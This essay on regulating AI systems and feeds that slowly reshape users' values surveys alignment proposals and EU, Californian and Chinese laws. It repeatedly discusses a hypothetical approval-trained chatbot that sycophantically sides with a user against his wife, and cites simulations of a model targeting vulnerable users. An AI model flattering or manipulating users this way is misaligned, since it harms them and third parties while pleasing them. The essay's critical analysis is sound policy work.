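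Defaults raise a different problem, because every default favours some outcome, as the end-of-life care forms did. Autoplay has to start either on or off. An official can still pick a setting without ranking ways of life, by finding out what people choose when they plan their evenings in advance. Officials could also require companies to ask each user during set-up, though the wording of the question would influence some of the answers. The distinction therefore applies to the reason for choosing a default, but not to the default's effect.

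A law that forbids one ranking objective, such as maximising watch time, leaves companies many others to choose from, but a law that imposes an objective may affect which political posts people see. When researchers built a ranking for Twitter based on what users said they wanted, it left out many posts from the other political side. If the law required feeds to promote compassion over insult, software would have to classify posts as one or the other, and it might rank an angry post about a corrupt minister lower.

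Regulating the conditions in which people form their values thus differs by degree from regulating the content of those values, and a government could present censorship as a concern for healthy conditions. The distinction still helps decide how much justification to demand. A disclosure rule should need little more than evidence that it works. The closer a rule comes to choosing people's values, the stronger its justification should be, and the justification for imposing such a rule on adults will seldom be strong enough.

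### Changing what AI systems are aligned to

Some researchers would change the standard developers use to judge an AI system's performance, so that pleasing users in ways that harm them no longer counts as success. They propose this instead of laws, which act on a product from outside.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role. They argue that RLHF already works partly in this way, since developers usually ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. A general chatbot would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is unsure what the user values and does not pretend to know the answer to a hard personal choice. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. By that standard, Tom's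 thumbs-up would not show that the chatbot had served him well.

The people affected would negotiate these norms for each kind of system. If they could not agree, developers could use norms they would probably have agreed to. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could instead run its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system harms third parties, as Tom's chatbot may have harmed his wife.

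This would protect users better than approval ratings do, but the hard questions remain. A hypothetical agreement is somebody's guess about what people would accept. A norm against manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, and the paper does not claim to settle which value changes are legitimate. It also concedes that society lacks some of the institutions people would need to endorse these norms together.

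In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, because a better chatbot would not change what its owner is paid for. They point out that a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in the feed, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. They suggest an intermediary that would bargain for thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much those users' lives had improved. They also suggest a set of AI representatives that could respond to fast-moving AI systems on the public's behalf.

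All this requires a way to distinguish values from cravings, fads and slogans. Edelman and colleagues call their approach "thick models of value". They compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what people say. Their main example is an experiment by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed Americans about moral questions, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked people what they would attend to in making the choice. Participants then judged which considerations were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

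That result is encouraging for a method of collective decision, but it does not show that the grammar is neutral. Some participants first said that the girl should follow the Bible, and after reflection spoke of letting her consult trusted mentors or connect the choice to her own faith. A believer could object that obedience to scripture was the value, and that the interview had replaced it with something more agreeable to liberals. The method also leaves out aims that are only means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, so someone would have to decide whether thrift is part of a good life or only a way to save money. The chatbot that conducted the interviews may also have influenced the values it was recording. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between moral help and subtle manipulation as an open question, and describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

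Masley makes a broader criticism in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, an essay that does not discuss either proposal. He distinguishes pluralist democracy, in which people with very different values share control without imposing one way of life, from homogenizing democracy, which looks for the true values of the good majority and makes everyone live by them. If a town that is 80% Catholic votes on every new building, its Muslims will probably never get a mosque. Masley adds that chatbots would become much more conservative if the public voted on their values, which many advocates of democratic AI would dislike. He proposes instead that communities with different outlooks have powerful models of their own.

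This criticism is stronger against the moral graph than against role-based norms. A procedure that identifies a population's wisest values, and then uses them to choose what a chatbot tells everybody, could make people more alike even if 89% of them consider it fair. Both groups of researchers do say they want many systems serving different ways of life. Masley objects to public votes on the views built into private products, but he accepts that the public should have a say over concentrated power and catastrophic risks.

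Separate models for separate communities would avoid imposing one view on everybody, but each model would still shape the people who judge it, as the two feeds did. A strict religious group's model might also make it harder for members to leave. Outsiders would need protection from such a model, which would again require rules that several communities could accept.

Sharing that power is hard in practice. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on a nine-member outside ethics board that Google announced after two years of preparation. One member, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, had made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people. Critics campaigned for other members to resign, and the board, which had no power to block anything, collapsed within about a week. A body that could set binding standards for chatbots would have to include people whose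 views many other members found offensive, and its members would have more to fight over.

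## What laws and proposed laws regulate

The main laws and proposals in this field regulate things that a court or regulator can observe, such as a technique of influence, a feature of an interface, the risks a whole service creates, the controls its users have, or the treatment of a group such as children. They do not forbid a company to change what people value. Any of them may also prevent some gradual change in values, but many depend on a decision that somebody would otherwise have made differently, and people whose values shift slowly may never make one that a court could identify.

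### Manipulative techniques: the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices outright, and Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice violates it only if every element is present. The table applies the elements to Tom's chatbot. Nobody designed it to manipulate him, but training on approval had made it sycophantic, and it agreed with his complaints about his wife for two months.

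| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | Tom's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Somebody markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Disputed, because nobody chose the flattery |
| The objective or the effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour | Probably, since an effect is enough |
| It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, as he heard one side each night but could have asked his wife |
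| The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for one man |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others | Possibly, and harm to his wife counts |

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "purposefully". On a strict reading, the company must have meant the chatbot to manipulate, and the claim fails. Under the Act's recitals, a provider need not intend significant harm, but a company can intend a technique without intending the resulting harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, the Commission goes further and accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. That describes Tom's chatbot fairly well. The claim would be stronger still if the company had measured the sycophancy, known that its training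 reward was increasing it, and kept the reward.

The element about the decision requires comparing what Tom did with what he would have done without the chatbot. Experiments can show that sycophantic replies make people less willing on average to repair a relationship, but not that Tom's marriage would have survived.

Ruth's case fails earlier because her feed weakened her respect for thrift gradually, and no particular choice marks the change. A lawyer could point to the expensive phone she bought in December, but its price is hardly significant harm, and she knew all the facts when she bought it. The ban covers distorted decisions but not changes in the standards by which a person decides.

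Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique. Loneliness after a quarrel is not a listed vulnerability. The law firm Goodwin (2025) considers the Act's obligations for ordinary chatbots minimal unless they engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

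### Risks across a whole service: the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers systemic risks from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks that their design and algorithms create each year, and must reduce them. These duties do not depend on anyone's individual decision. The risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being and negative effects on civic discourse. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

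In 2026 the Commission used these duties against addictive design. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, issued that February. The Commission said that infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent push notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. It also thought that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and that the company would have to change the basic design of its service. The same month, the Commission opened proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly because Shein rewards people with points for using its app.

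The Commission then preliminarily found in July that the same four kinds of feature on Meta's Facebook and Instagram may also break the DSA, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

In a preliminary finding, the Commission accuses a company of a breach and gives its reasons. The company can then inspect the evidence, reply to it and offer binding commitments. Only a final decision establishes a breach, and Fakti.bg's account of the Meta case, written after the Commission's next proposal in November, mentions none. Commitments can settle a case much faster. In 2024 TikTok agreed to permanently withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded users of its Lite app with points for watching videos, less than four months after the Commission opened its case.

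These duties come closer than any other EU rules to covering gradual change. A regulator can ask what the ranking does to millions of people over several years, without having to find a person whom the feed misled. A platform could answer with regional trials that outside researchers cannot run. If a feed moved political opinion the way X's did in the 2023 experiment, the platform would at least have to consider whether that counts as a risk to civic discourse.

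But the duty concerns negative effects, so somebody must first judge a change to be bad. That is easy for poor sleep but harder for a population's loss of interest in thrift, and the Commission has so far relied on well-being rather than on values. The DSA also applies mainly to search engines and services that carry other people's content, so it is uncertain how much of a chatbot's conversation it covers.

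A voluntary code of practice under the AI Act comes closer to covering chatbots. It calls for developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes strategically distorting the beliefs, as well as the behaviour, of large populations. Because "strategic" suggests a deliberate campaign, the definition may not cover a chatbot that agrees with everyone when nobody intended it to.

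### Interface design: the Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, which deals with design directly. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies in the same form in every member state. According to the explanatory memorandum of the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the old directive predates the attention economy, and unfair digital practices threaten people's mental and physical well-being as well as their money. The new rules would apply only to dealings between businesses and consumers.

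The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states' governments had taken a position on it when it appeared. PocketGamer.biz's *Have your say* reports that the public can comment until at least 14 January 2027. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force.

Article 10 would forbid companies to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, which binds only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers. Article 10 would bind every business with an online interface.

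An annex would ban ten tricks in all circumstances, including fake notifications, false claims that a product is nearly sold out, and repeated requests to reconsider a cancellation. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a guide from the British technology industry's trade body, finds the general ban somewhat vague and sees the list as the remedy. The list is also easier to enforce than the general ban. EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argued a year before the proposal that proving manipulation in court takes years, and that companies introduce new tricks in the meantime.

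The traditional test in consumer law is whether a practice made people buy something they would not otherwise have bought. That test makes little sense for a free feed, where users buy nothing. Article 3(3) of the proposal therefore confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains. The law could then protect a user's decision to watch another video.

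The clause protects how she spends her evenings more than it protects her values. If a regulator asks whether the feed distorted her decision to keep watching bicycle restorations in December, the answer depends on whether the comparison uses her January or her December preferences, and the proposal does not specify which. A court would probably use consumers' preferences at the time of the decision, so the comparison would leave out any change that had already happened.

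Tom's case shows a different limit, because his decision to leave his wife is not a commercial matter, even though his decision to open the chatbot every evening is transactional. It is also unclear whether flattery in a chatbot's answers is part of its "interface", a word that fits buttons and menus better than advice.

### The off switch for addictive features

Article 17 deals with features that keep people using a product. It applies where a company intends its design to encourage "compulsive or excessive" use, or could reasonably foresee that it would. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adult users would have to be able to switch off:

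- autoplay, and any other uninterrupted consumption without regular breaks;
- notifications that have nothing to do with the user's own activity;
- rewards for using the product at set times or more often, such as daily streaks;
- features that simulate a relationship with a person.

Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that users could disable these features one at a time or all together, and that some educational and scientific services would be exempt. A breach would count as unfair in itself, so a regulator would not have to show that the feature distorted the average consumer's decisions.

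The fourth item covers companion chatbots. A user could stop a chatbot from saying it had missed them and still get its help with letters. But the list does not mention personalised ranking or sycophancy. Ruth could turn off autoplay and still get a feed that had learned which videos would change her tastes, and Tom's chatbot could still agree with him in a flat tone.

Many critics wanted the features off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered requiring this for everyone. The Commission rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She replies that enjoying a service is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing how to hold them there longer than they intended. She also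 expects firms to repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they made refusal tedious and then blamed the law.

Politicians have taken up the same argument. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak calls the choice of an opt-out a "historic mistake". The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an opt-out leaves all the responsibility with users of apps whose design undermines their choice. Her Social Democratic group wants addictive features to stay off until a user expressly agrees to them. In its case against TikTok, the Commission itself treated optional screen-time tools as inadequate in February, which supports these objections.

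Both arrangements leave users free to choose, so the dispute is about people who never open the settings. Suppose 60% of users would rather not have autoplay, and a fifth of users, whatever they prefer, get round to changing a setting they dislike:

| Starting position | Have autoplay but don't want it | Want autoplay but don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| On, with an off switch | 48% | 0% |
| Off, with an on switch | 0% | 32% |

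Starting with autoplay off gives fewer people the wrong setting. If only 40% disliked autoplay, the two figures would swap, and starting with it on and offering an off switch would do better. The harm from each wrong setting also matters, since losing an hour's sleep may be worse than having to press play. Companies have a reason to advertise an on switch and make an off switch hard to find, so the fraction of people who use each will differ.

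The best available figure comes from the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in. That is a modest majority, and people who already want the EU to act are a poor sample of the public. The voluntary limits that people set in the *Digital Addiction* experiment are stronger evidence. They suggest that a prominent switch would help, but that hiding it would lose most of the benefit.

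Neither default does much to change preferences that a feature has already formed. Someone who has watched with autoplay for five years may turn it back on within a minute because they sincerely prefer it. A default could matter more for people who join later, because their habits would form without the feature.

### What "addictive" means in law

Two proposals of autumn 2026, the Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, are the first EU texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows that the features called addictive cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive"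 or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

The clinical point has some merit, and legislators would do better to avoid suggesting a diagnosis, but Article 17 does not require one. It covers any design that foreseeably encourages excessive use, and a company with such a design must provide a switch. A threshold this loose would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban.

The looseness remains a problem for companies trying to comply. National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* notes that almost any engaging feature encourages use and that the proposal never defines when use becomes excessive. The article expects firms' own records to settle many cases, because a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly argue that it did not foresee the effect. Under Article 34, a court or regulator could demand evidence of how a practice works and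 affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against the company.

Those records show that a feature increased use, but not that the use was excessive. One workable standard for excess would be the user's own plans. A regulator could compare how long people say they want to spend on an app with how long they actually spend, or offer a sample of them a tool for setting limits and see how many take it. Under this standard, long use that a person intended, such as finishing a long novel, would not count as excessive. The standard would fail for people whose plans have changed along with their habits, and for them the law would need an outside measure, such as sleep.

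Industry groups also object to the proposal as a whole. CCIA (2026) argues that it overlaps with existing EU rules. In a joint letter sent before the proposal, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and other trade bodies stressed that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence for a new law insufficiently robust. The board was reviewing the 2024 study of existing consumer law, so its criticism does not apply to the later impact assessment. That assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Any such estimate depends on which hours count as lost, and people whose preferences have changed may not consider those hours lost.

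Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often bans deceptive design already, and blames its failure to stop the practices on the case-by-case assessments it requires. She also warns of an overlap between Articles 10 and 17. A company accused of manipulation under Article 10 might defend itself by pointing to the off switch it provided under Article 17, and the text does not clearly rule this out.

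Some academics and campaigners had asked for more. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform law, wanted the blacklist to include addictive practices. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) proposed that firms keep logs of their design decisions and let regulators see what a system was optimised for. Of all the suggestions in this debate, EDRi's bears most directly on influence incentives, because it would show regulators the system's objective rather than its interface.

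### Children and other vulnerable people

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would cover services such as social networks, video platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. These services would have to check users' ages by methods that protect privacy. Where the Act regulates addictive design for minors, its rules would replace those of the Digital Fairness Act. On other services under the Digital Fairness Act, minors should not have the four kinds of addictive feature at all, according to *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons*. The Belgian MEP Liesbet Sommen has asked why adults should not get the safer default that the KIDS Act would give children.

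This protection could affect values more than any warning would, because it acts before a habit forms and does not rely on a child to resist one. But it ends at 18, and removing streaks and autoplay does not regulate what a chatbot tells a child. Enforcement could also be messy. According to National Law Review, authorities might supervise a single social network along three separate tracks for closely related conduct.

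Adults can also count as vulnerable. The existing directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and Article 5(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would add any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. If a practice is likely to affect mainly a group of such people, and the company could reasonably foresee this, a regulator would judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group.

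For chatbots trained on user approval, a test based on the average consumer would miss harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users whom the model targeted in simulations by Williams and colleagues. A test based on the vulnerable group might catch it, but the regulator would still have to identify the group and show that the company could have foreseen how its model would behave toward them.

The protection is weaker for advertising. The EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment had favoured a broad ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities. The proposal would ban only profiling-based advertisements that target known minors or use sensitive data, such as health data.

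### American statutes and the First Amendment

California's SB 976 (2024) defines an addictive feed by how it works, without using the word "excessive". With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. A platform may not give such a feed to someone it knows to be a minor without a parent's consent. From January 2027, a platform must have that consent unless it has reasonably established that the user is an adult.

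A regulator can check compliance without measuring anyone's compulsion. The rule also removes the means by which a feed could learn to shape a particular child, whether or not any harm has appeared, so it limits gradual influence more than most rules that mention manipulation. But the rule is broad, and treats a feed based on a girl's love of astronomy the same as one based on her anxieties about her weight. A parent's consent also lifts the restriction entirely.

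Whether such laws are constitutional depends on whether ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts under its own content standards. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no such standards. A platform therefore weakens its claim to be an editor when it says that its feed simply gives people what they want.

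NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged SB 976 as well. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for the time being. It reasoned that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on facts about that algorithm, which a trade association could not establish for all its members at once. The court blocked a provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it restricted the content of speech. The ruling did not settle whether the state may restrict a particular company's feed. That November, Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own suits, in which they can present facts about their own algorithms.

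SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

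Earlier drafts would also have restricted unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining provisions require disclosure that the user is talking to software and address a few grave dangers. Tom already knew he was talking to software, so he would have learned nothing from the disclosure, and the law does not cover training on approval. An occasional break might interrupt a teenager's evening, but it is unlikely to change the effect of the software agreeing with its user for two months.

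### Trials over addictive design

In a lawsuit, by contrast, a court can compensate an injury that built up over years without tracing it to any one decision. In the first of the California trials against social media companies, a young woman said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies disputed the verdict.

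American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers based the case on how the platforms were designed. The jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether that carelessness was a substantial factor in her illness. It did not have to find that the platforms harm every user, and its verdict does not decide the thousands of similar claims.

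The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer law, but that case was mostly about what the company had told the public about children's safety.

A lawsuit over a chatbot came close to testing the speech defence. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

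Damages give companies a reason to look for slow harms that their metrics don't show. But a claimant needs an injury that the law recognises, such as depression, and must feel wronged enough to sue. Ruth no longer respects thrift as she used to, but she has no illness and no complaint. If she did sue, a jury might reasonably wonder what remedy she wanted.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI services for comment. The draft addressed emotional dependence more directly than the EU or California had. It would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, step in when either became extreme, remind people to pause after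 two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

The draft also prohibited services that damage people's relationships with one another. If a regulator read that clause broadly, it would cover Tom's chatbot regardless of anyone's intent, and the regulator would not need to prove that he would otherwise have stayed married. None of the EU and Californian rules above addresses his case as directly.

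The same document requires training data to reflect core socialist values, and forbids content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. The state would protect people from a company's influence over their attachments while directing the influence that remains. The protections can also support state control, because a provider that must record how dependent and distressed its users are will hold an intimate file on each of them that officials can obtain. A government could adopt the two-hour reminder and the easy exit without these content rules or records, since neither measure requires knowing what a user believes.

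### The rules compared

In the table, "gap" means what each rule does not cover when a product slowly changes what its users value. The entry for China describes the December 2025 draft.

| Rule | Target | Trigger | Evidence needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative technique | A distorted decision with significant harm | The technique, its effect on the decision, and the harm | Changes with no identifiable decision; unplanned sycophancy is disputed |
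| DSA risk duties | The whole service | A systemic risk to well-being, civic discourse or other listed interests | The platform's assessments, data and remedies | Somebody must judge the change negative; chatbots are only partly covered |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Interface design | Likely deception, manipulation or distortion of economic behaviour | The design, or simply its presence on the blacklist | Takes consumers as it finds them; private decisions fall outside |
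| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | User control | Intended or foreseeable compulsive or excessive use | The company's tests and usage records | Leaves ranking and training rewards alone; satisfied users will not switch off |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | Use of a covered service by a minor | Age checks and the service's design | Ends at 18 |
| California SB 976 | Minors' personalised feeds | Ranking based on data about the user | How the feed works, and the user's age | Parents can consent; adults get no protection |
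| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Possible confusion with a human, talk of suicide, or a known minor | Notices, procedures and records | Flattery from a chatbot that admits to being software |
| American negligence claims | Careless design | An injury to a particular person | Carelessness, and its part in the injury | A change in values is not an injury |
| China's draft measures | Emotional dependence and content | Signs of dependence or extreme emotion, long use, or forbidden content | Monitoring of users and of outputs | Limits companies' influence on values but not the state's |
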